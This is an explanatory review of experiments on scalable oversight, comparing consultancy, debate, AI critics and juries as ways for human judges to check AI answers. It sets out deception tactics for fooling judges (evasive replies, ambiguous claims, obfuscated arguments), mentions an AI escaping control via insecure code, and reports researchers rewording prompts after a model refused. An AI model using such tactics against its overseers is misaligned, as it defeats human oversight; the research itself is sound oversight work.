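A judge who always defers to the consultant is right whenever the consultant argues for the right answer, so the judge's accuracy is q. That is 50% under consultancy, and 75% under open consultancy with a model that is right 75% of the time. If judges reach 72% with debate, debate looks 22 points better than deferring under consultancy but 3 points worse than deferring under open consultancy, even though the debates are the same.

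How much a judge's skill helps also depends on how often the model argues for the right answer. Someone who accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones scores 70% under consultancy, 20 points better than deferring to the model. Under open consultancy with the same model, this judge scores 75%, the same as deferring. If the model improves until it is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 78% and would do 12 points better by always agreeing. To beat deferring to this improved model, a judge must reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones.

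Consultancy produces as many cases where the adviser is wrong as cases where it is right, so researchers can study both equally well, and judges can't do well just by trusting the adviser. But Recchia and colleagues argue that in practice, people who evaluate an AI system will often know or guess what it claims, and will expect it to be right. Open consultancy reproduces that situation. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", which gave participants a good reason to defer to it.

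A high score for open consultancy may depend on the honesty of current models, which usually choose the right answer when they know it. Roger (2024), who coined the term, proposed a harder test in *Open consultancy*. He would train the adviser to choose and defend its answers as convincingly as possible. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues trained the adviser this way, so both used an easier version.

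### People in the AI system's place

Human debaters may lie badly for lack of practice, so Irving and Askell suggest letting them practise against each other and keeping those who win most often. If skilled liars then beat equally skilled honest opponents, debate has a weakness that an AI system could also exploit. If the honest side wins, the evidence is less conclusive, because someone might still find a better way to lie.

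People can't imitate everything an AI system can do. Some versions of debate include cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the argument. UK AISI wants researchers to test cross-examination with people but notes that this requires careful design, because nobody can save a copy of a person's state of mind.

### Practice, pay and the order of events

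Judges need practice, but showing them the correct answers during the test can undermine it. Bowman and colleagues did this after every question so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the AI system worked. This would be impossible for questions without known answers, and the researchers planned to have people practise on a different task in future. In this experiment the feedback seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy with the AI system rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

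Pay can affect how hard people try. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues told half the participants about a £6 bonus, which people would earn if a language model became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their questions. Nobody earned it. Telling people about the bonus had no detectable effect, but they had little way of knowing how to win it, so the result is weak evidence about paying for accuracy. In the second study, everyone received $17.50 per question, and people recruited later also got $15 for each correct answer. The researchers changed the instructions about time when they added this payment, so comparing earlier and later recruits can't isolate the effect of the money.

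Researchers must also decide whether each person tries one condition or several. Bowman and colleagues used a within-person design, in which the same people answered 100 questions with the AI system and then 100 others without it. This removes differences in ability between people from the comparison, which is important with only four people per task. But one condition can affect the next. As Bowman and colleagues note, practice would improve the later, unaided answers and make the AI system look less useful; tiredness would do the opposite. Randomising the order for each person would have balanced these effects across the group.

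In a between-person design, each person tries only one condition, so trying one condition can't affect their results in another, but the study needs more people. Recchia and colleagues tested two things at once in their sample of 192. They randomly assigned whether each participant saw arguments for both sides and, separately, whether they were told about the bonus. This created four groups, and both comparisons used all 192 participants.

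Asking for the judge's opinion more than once helps. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues asked participants how likely each answer was at three points: before any help, after reading the model's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Researchers can use the first estimate to distinguish a judge whom the model persuaded from one who already agreed with it. The difference between the second and third estimates shows the effect of the online research.

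The researchers analysed these probabilities as log-odds, or log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a move from 50% to 75% counts the same as a move from 90% to about 96%, because both triple the odds. Making a first guess might also help the judge. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people working with an AI system did worse when they saw its answer before they could try the problem themselves. Judges who always guess first may therefore do better in a study than they would in ordinary use.

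### Measuring the result

Accuracy is the simplest outcome. When a judge chooses between two answers, researchers usually count the verdict as correct if the judge gives the right answer a probability above 50%. But when a model is mostly right, accuracy mainly reflects whether judges accept its right answers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a new method raises the share of its errors that judges catch from 30% to 50%. If the share of its right answers that judges accept falls from 95% to 90%, accuracy rises only from 79% to 80%.

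Researchers should therefore also report accuracy for the cases in which the model is wrong, because training on the judge's verdicts would reward any error the judge missed. These cases are scarce. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the model was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions. Accuracy on these cases isn't enough by itself either, because a judge who rejected every answer would catch every error.

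A judge is well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy, so that the answers she gives an 80% chance of being right are right about 80% of the time. This matters if developers want to give confident verdicts more weight in training. But calibration alone isn't enough. A judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated when half the answers are right, but her verdicts don't help developers tell right answers from wrong ones.

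The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% scores 0.04, one who gives it 20% scores 0.64, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honest reporting. A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

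Some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score. Recchia and colleagues report averages of 0.329 and 0.376 for their two main groups without giving the formula. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 in the single-answer version and 0.5 in the doubled version, so both groups did worse than that baseline if the reported scores are single-answer and better if they are doubled.

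None of these measures directly shows whether the AI system would gain by lying, which is crucial if developers train it on the judge's verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 80% and 60%, the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. A positive difference means the system does better by arguing for the true answer.

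A judge who believes everything gets a score of 0, because they accept lies as readily as the truth. Accuracy can hide this problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who always believed the model would have been over 90% accurate but would have given it no reason to be truthful.

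They tried the measure on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, sometimes with a calculator that the judge didn't have. For the results they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which simplifies their formula to 2 × (p_true − p_false), so halving the published scores gives the gap between the two probabilities. That gap was 68 to 71 percentage points for debate, 62 for the unaided judge and 61 for a judge who read a single one-sided argument. For consultancy, in which the judge could also question the adviser, it was 14 to 18 points. The researchers suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. One weak model did all the judging, so the methods might rank differently with human judges.

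The two versions of the measure can also rank methods differently. Suppose that one method gives a p_true of 30% and a p_false of 10%, while another gives 80% and 40%. The first method scores higher on the logarithmic version (1.10 against 0.69), even though its judge doubts most true answers. The second scores higher on the squared version, because its gap between p_true and p_false is 40 points rather than 20.

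Both versions assume that the AI system argues for a false answer as well as a truly dishonest system would, but the models in this experiment lied only because the researchers told them to. An average score can also hide a few questions on which the judge rewards lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend also looking at the worst scores, because one piece of insecure code that gets past the judge could be enough for an AI system to escape its developers' control.

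## Does simple AI help make people better judges?

The simplest way to help a judge is to let them consult an AI system before they decide, often the same system they are judging. They might chat with it, read its criticism of an answer, or look at the sources it found. A more elaborate oversight method is worth the extra effort only if it helps judges more than this does.

Earlier research on teams of people and AI gives reason for modest expectations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in a meta-analysis. As Recchia and colleagues report, the teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to do worse than this benchmark when making decisions and better when creating content. They usually beat both the person and the AI if the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI if the AI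 was better. Scalable oversight combines both unfavourable conditions, because people must make decisions about tasks where the AI is better. The pattern may be changing, though, since the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall loss or gain.

### An early success

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported a much better result. Participants answered exam questions and took a timed reading test, both with four options per question, and could consult a chatbot that often made mistakes.

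| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, people beat both their own unaided scores and the model's best score by wide margins. The scores come from only four people per task, but all of them got more than 71% right with the model.

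The participants thought their questioning had helped. On the exam questions, they asked the model for definitions and facts before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the model's memory in between, to see whether it would contradict itself. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic.

They also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 81% of those. A developer who trained a model on these near-certain verdicts would reward a wrong answer almost one time in five.

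### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

This can produce an impressive score. Suppose that each question has two options, and that a person knows the answers to 30% of them and guesses the rest. She scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A model scores 75%. If she answers the 30% she knows and copies the model on everything else, and the model is equally accurate there, she scores

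0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825

The pair beats both the person and the model without her finding any flaw in the model's answers. The extra 7.5 points come from questions that she already knew how to answer and the model would have got wrong. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy gives 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points. Once the model correctly answers every question she knows, the gain is zero.

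The real exam scores fit this account closely. With four options, someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. The participants' unaided score of 57% implies that k was about 43%. If they had answered those questions themselves and copied the model's direct answers to the rest, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which matches their actual score. This doesn't prove the account, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard. Copying its answers would then have produced a lower score, and questioning the model might have made up the difference.

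The evidence from the conversations is also ambiguous. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This pattern is consistent with people answering easy questions from memory and consulting the model about the others, but people who cross-examined the model skilfully would also send more messages about hard questions and get more of them wrong.

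The reading test is better evidence that people checked the model's work. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in that test. They point out that few participants could have already known the answers, because they didn't have time to read the whole story. Instead, participants asked the model for quotations or key terms and looked for them in the text. This is real oversight, but it requires a trustworthy text to search.

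### Questions that people could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether chatting with a model helped people answer questions they knew little about. These were the two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban on which participants scored 55% unaided. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions. When the researchers had asked the model, GPT-3.5, the same four questions directly, it had answered exactly three correctly. The instructions to participants included the questioning techniques that participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had recommended.

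After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its original answers.

According to the published counts, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, so they rejected about 38% of its errors. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. They therefore scored lower than if they had copied the model, which was right 75% of the time. To beat that score, they needed to reject its errors at more than three times the rate of its right answers, but they rejected them at only about twice the rate.

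The 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong option by accident, already knew the answer or broke the rules by looking it up. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which people exposed a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from the model's replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that could keep a false story consistent.

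Before they started chatting, half the participants also read a model-written argument for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Only the 69% is significantly below the model's 75%, but this doesn't establish that the arguments helped, because the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved.

The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who had read them were significantly more accurate in those cases, and the researchers saw no matching loss when the model was right. A likely reason is that the arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, chatting multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's answer by about 3 if they had read both arguments and by about 5 if they had not. But the researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, and it rests on one question per person,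 or about 96 answers in each group. The result is a good reason to run another experiment in which the model gives more wrong answers.

### Checking the answer online

Participants in that study had a median of seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks and used the internet to check GPT-4's answers. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

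The list did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%. This result is fairly informative, at least for these 48 questions, because the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse with the list to 1 point better. The quality of the list partly explains the result. Experts who reviewed the questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the list's suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

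More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after 20 minutes of trying to check it. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases.

People can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer after searching and finding nothing that contradicts it. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise her confidence from 75% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.125), or 86%. But for wrong answers, she would find a contradiction half the time and lower her confidence to zero, so her average confidence in them would fall to 43%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants must have missed or discounted contrary evidence, or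 found misleading information online.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This fits the notes of several participants, who wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so trusted it more. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct", as the instructions had said. The experiment can't separate the two biases, but researchers could do so by telling half the participants that the same answers came from a person with the same success rate.

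Ten other people answered the questions using online research alone, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers, perhaps because most of them stayed close to those answers. If so, the AI may have lowered the scores of those who were best at research and raised the scores of those who were worst. But this group was very small, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to it.

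Recchia and colleagues say that their null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general, because they tested only two simple kinds of help on questions with two options and did not test longer debates. Expert judges might also show less confirmation bias. Still, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by consulting a leading model that argued for its own answer.

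### Criticism written by AI

A chatbot that defends its own answer does little to help the judge find its mistakes. Developers can instead train a model to criticise answers. Saunders and colleagues did this in 2022. OpenAI extended the idea to realistic programming tasks with CriticGPT, a model described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug. They rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. Because the contractors knew about at least one bug in the code, they could tell whether a critique had found it, which made their ratings more consistent.

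CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that helped train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. When reviewers edited its critiques, they mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own. These teams found more problems than people alone and about as many as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false or trivial reports than CriticGPT.

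Testing critiques only on code that contains bugs can't show how critiques would affect ratings of ordinary code, most of which may be sound. Suppose one program in ten has a serious bug, and raters who read critiques catch 80% of these but also mark down 20% of the sound programs. Out of 100 programs, they would correctly mark down 8 and wrongly mark down 18. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the best balance between missed bugs and false alarms. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data at each balance and compare the resulting models, which they considered too expensive. They therefore assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

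They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when people re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique. Some of this gap must reflect real errors, but the comparison is uneven because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. People may also lower a correct rating after reading a persuasive critique.

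### Letting the AI choose what people rate

In all these experiments, people looked at every answer, including those where the AI was much more reliable than they were. A team at Google DeepMind instead gave people only the cases where the AI was unsure. The team introduced the work in a December 2024 post (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues), and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

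The task was to decide whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its final rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched it. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

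On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, or about 30 more correct ratings than the AI alone. This gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff from among those that worked best on these same sentences. A similar strategy may explain the exam results, with people answering the questions they knew and relying on the AI for the rest.

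Dividing the work this way gives people the cases where they are better than the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did well in such cases. Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could still help people on the sentences it was unsure about. They gave each of nine groups of raters a different kind of help and compared them with raters who had none.

Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved accuracy. These raters were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for unaided raters. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse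 than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters a full argument for each possible rating neither helped nor harmed their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

The benefit of quotations is plausible, but this result alone is weak evidence for it. If no form of help worked and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. The researchers then collected more ratings with quotations, and the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% earlier. Some raters had gained practice by then, so the quotations can't be credited with the whole two-point gain.

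A third round of experiments suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters now got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round, and combining their majority vote with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now significantly reduced their accuracy. The same display had no clear overall effect on less practised raters, so a company that tested it only on newcomers could have adopted it without knowing it would make experienced raters less accurate.

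## Does debate lead human judges to the truth?

People who rely on a single AI adviser have little protection from its mistakes, partly because they tend to trust it. In a debate, a second AI system can win by pointing out the first one's mistakes. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether this helps human judges find the truth, at first with people as debaters and later with language models. Judges have done best when the debaters could quote from a text the judges had not read. On other kinds of questions, the results range from outright failure to modest gains.

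### Physics puzzles and slippery debaters

The first sustained attempt to test this took place at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people about puzzles from a physics book. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one.

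The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They preferred this target to a comparison with a control group because it was quicker to check and they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a small one. Their work is therefore more useful as a list of ways to cheat than as an estimate of how accurate judges are.

At first, the debaters exchanged short statements in ordinary prose, and the researchers planned to show the transcripts to workers on MTurk. Those workers tended to rush, so the researchers switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the method did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. They could also break the problem down misleadingly and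 then make claims that were individually true.

The researchers responded with a stricter format. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the other side's claims. The opponent must concede or challenge each objection. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, and the debate keeps narrowing until the judge has to decide a small, specific point, which determines who wins the debate.

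The stricter format exposed a problem with ambiguous language. Suppose a debater wants to show that a week has eight days. She claims that Monday to Thursday is four days, Thursday to Sunday is four days, and the two periods do not overlap. If the debate narrows to either of the first two claims, she says she was counting Thursday. If it narrows to the claim about overlap, she says the first period stops when Thursday begins. Each claim is true on some reading, but no single reading makes all three true.

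The remedy was to let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent. A copy saved just after the first claim has no information about where the debate will go next. When the other side asks whether Thursday counts, the copy has to commit to an answer that the other side can quote. The researchers devised approximations of this for human debaters, including a version for teams of two.

Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but UK AISI notes that more recent experiments with human debaters have left it out. Researchers also continue to study debate without such rules, as in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

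### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a tactic that defeats even the stricter rules. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake, without knowing where it is. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because she solved the problem another way, but she can't find the mistake either. She can only say that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

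Their simplest illustration comes from number theory. A computer can prove that a certain enormous number has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some size X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors, which is far harder than proving they exist.

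Spot checks do little to help a judge find a mistake in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks 20 at random. She has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. If she began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the argument had such a flaw, 20 clean checks should lower her estimate only to 49.5%.

In debates about factors, a judge might learn to distrust the liar's style of argument. But Barnes and Christiano could find no such warning sign in obfuscated arguments about physics, and they believed a debater could construct such an argument for every puzzle they had been studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then assumes it and looks for another. If her answer is wrong and she makes ten independent claims like this, the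 chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, yet no single claim looks suspicious. The evidence consists of worked examples, which show that the tactic is possible but not how often it would fool a judge.

Earlier mathematical results suggested that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are too long for anyone to read. Those proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the other's mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have ordinary limits, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or would still hold despite a few. They think many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check. Theorists have since designed a format called prover–estimator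 debate to avoid the problem in some cases, but UK AISI lists it as untested.

### Stories that the judge has not read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues returned to simpler debates and easier questions in two experiments on reading comprehension. People who knew a long story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story did no better with these arguments than without them, and adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference. Judges did improve when people picked out relevant passages for them, so they seem to have needed evidence from the story more than advocacy.

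In 2023, Michael and colleagues combined the two. The debaters, students from New York University's competitive debating team, could support their arguments with quotations the judge knew were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. The 10-point gap in the experiment by Michael and colleagues is a fairer measure of what the second debater adds, because both groups of judges saw quotations from the story.

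Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. AI judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. Supporters of debate hope for this result because training would make debaters more persuasive. But in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. This makes consultancy look worse than it would with a more careful judge. He adds that accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill in a later study with a better-calibrated AI judge.

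The genuine quotations probably matter a lot, because a liar can quote selectively but can't invent a sentence in the story. The judge therefore always has some evidence that neither side can fake. The single pixel served the same purpose in Irving and Askell's debates about photographs. Debaters who argue about medicine or economics can cite sources too, but someone has to check that the sources are right.

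### Judges who cannot program

A group at New York University tried to test debate with a real gap in skill between judges and debaters. Five judges who could not program decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Language models acted as the debaters and consultants. The judges could search the web, but on average they visited less than one site per question.

The group ran two pilots, with a total of 20 debates and 20 consultancies, and then dropped the project in that form. On easy questions, the models argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges did well even with a single adviser. On harder questions, the models made mistakes on both sides. One model, Claude 3 Opus, also refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers had to remove any mention of lying.

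The pilots provide little evidence about debate because they lacked a skilled liar. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the same design might work today if the models will argue for wrong answers.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have a view on a question, and they may simply side with whichever debater shares it. Rahman and colleagues studied this in 2025 using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and found that debate led to better judgments than consultancy.

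Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar topics, on which people's beliefs are probably weaker. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

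Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants were not supposed to look anything up, so they had to rely on the debaters for facts. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other insisted that no aircraft could fly that fast reliably.

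The table sets this experiment beside the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judges decided | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | People | Physics puzzles | A target of over 90% right | Free-form debates were unreliable |
| Parrish and colleagues, two studies | People | Questions about a story they had not fully read | No arguments | No improvement |
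| Michael and colleagues | People | Questions about a hidden story | Consultancy | 84% right, against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Questions about a hidden story | No help | 88% right, against 60% |
| New York University pilots | Language models | What a piece of code would output | Consultancy | Too few convincing lies for a fair test |
| Rahman and colleagues | Language models | Claims about COVID-19 and climate change | Consultancy | Debate did better |
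| Carro and colleagues | Language models | Claims about science and technology | Judges' own first answers | From 41% to 58% right |
| Carro and colleagues | One language model (consultancy) | Claims about science and technology | Judges' own first answers | From 51% to 49% right |

### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

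| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after a correction for the number of tests), but the change after consultancy is not (p = 1.0). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Showing that the two groups differ requires comparing them directly, because one change can be significant and the other not even when the real effects are equal. For example, two equally good diets could give results that fall just on either side of the threshold for significance.

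The estimated advantage of debate depends on how it is measured. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points lower to 24 points higher (p ≈ 0.25). Comparing changes in accuracy instead gives debate a 19-point advantage, with an interval from 1 to 36 points (p ≈ 0.035). Adjusting for whether each judge was right at first gives an advantage of about 12 points (p ≈ 0.09).

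Comparing the changes probably makes debate look more effective than it is, because its judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. People who are partly guessing tend to move back towards 50% on a second attempt, whatever they read in between. The consultancy group was also more likely to hold the correct view of the general topic at the start (60%, compared with 51% of the debate group).

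The same paper includes two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among 324 judges, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. This is much stronger evidence that people became more accurate after reading a debate, although the gain is 10 points instead of 16. The change in accuracy is then about 13 points better for debate than for consultancy (p ≈ 0.10). Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the consultancy group, which had only 80 people.

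In this sample, adding a second debater mainly stopped judges from abandoning a right answer. Among judges who were wrong at first, 35% switched to the right answer after debate and 41% after consultancy. Among judges who were right at first, 11% switched to the wrong answer after debate, compared with 44% after consultancy. That makes sense if people tend to follow a lone adviser, who is wrong half the time. The 33-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), but nobody predicted it, so another experiment should test it.

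The comparison has other weaknesses. Carro and colleagues say they assigned people to subtopics at random, but don't say they did the same for debate or consultancy. Average pay was about £17 an hour in the debate group and £11 in the consultancy group. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, although the group sizes in their results add up to 493. Some of the people they dropped had failed an attention check after reading the material. If the two groups lost different kinds of people, that could have affected the results.

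The answer key is also less reliable than in the experiments with stories. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not ask experts to verify them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another, such as a Concorde accident instead of the American ban. They were right 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction, and about 0.14 before it). The researchers note that this score is almost the same as after an ordinary debate. But with a confidence interval of roughly 14 points either way, the two scores could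 easily differ by as much as the whole benefit of debate, so we still don't know whether the benefit carries over.

### Juries

Nearly all debate experiments use one judge at a time. In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury of people with different weaknesses might be harder to exploit.

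Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 46% and 65%. Both improvements are statistically significant (p = 0.028), but after the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than simple voting.

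Condorcet's jury theorem predicts about this much improvement. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

This gives 63%, the same as the simple vote, when applied to the 59% accuracy of all 324 judges after a debate. The jury appears to average out individual errors, which can't correct a mistake most members share. In groups where most members began with a false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 86% in the other groups.

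Discussion was less useful than voting. When small groups of judges talked for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Confidence was informative before the discussions, when judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. But they made only 28% of the judgments, so a developer who trained a model only on those would have more accurate data but much less of it.

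### People and AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Llama, another small model, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

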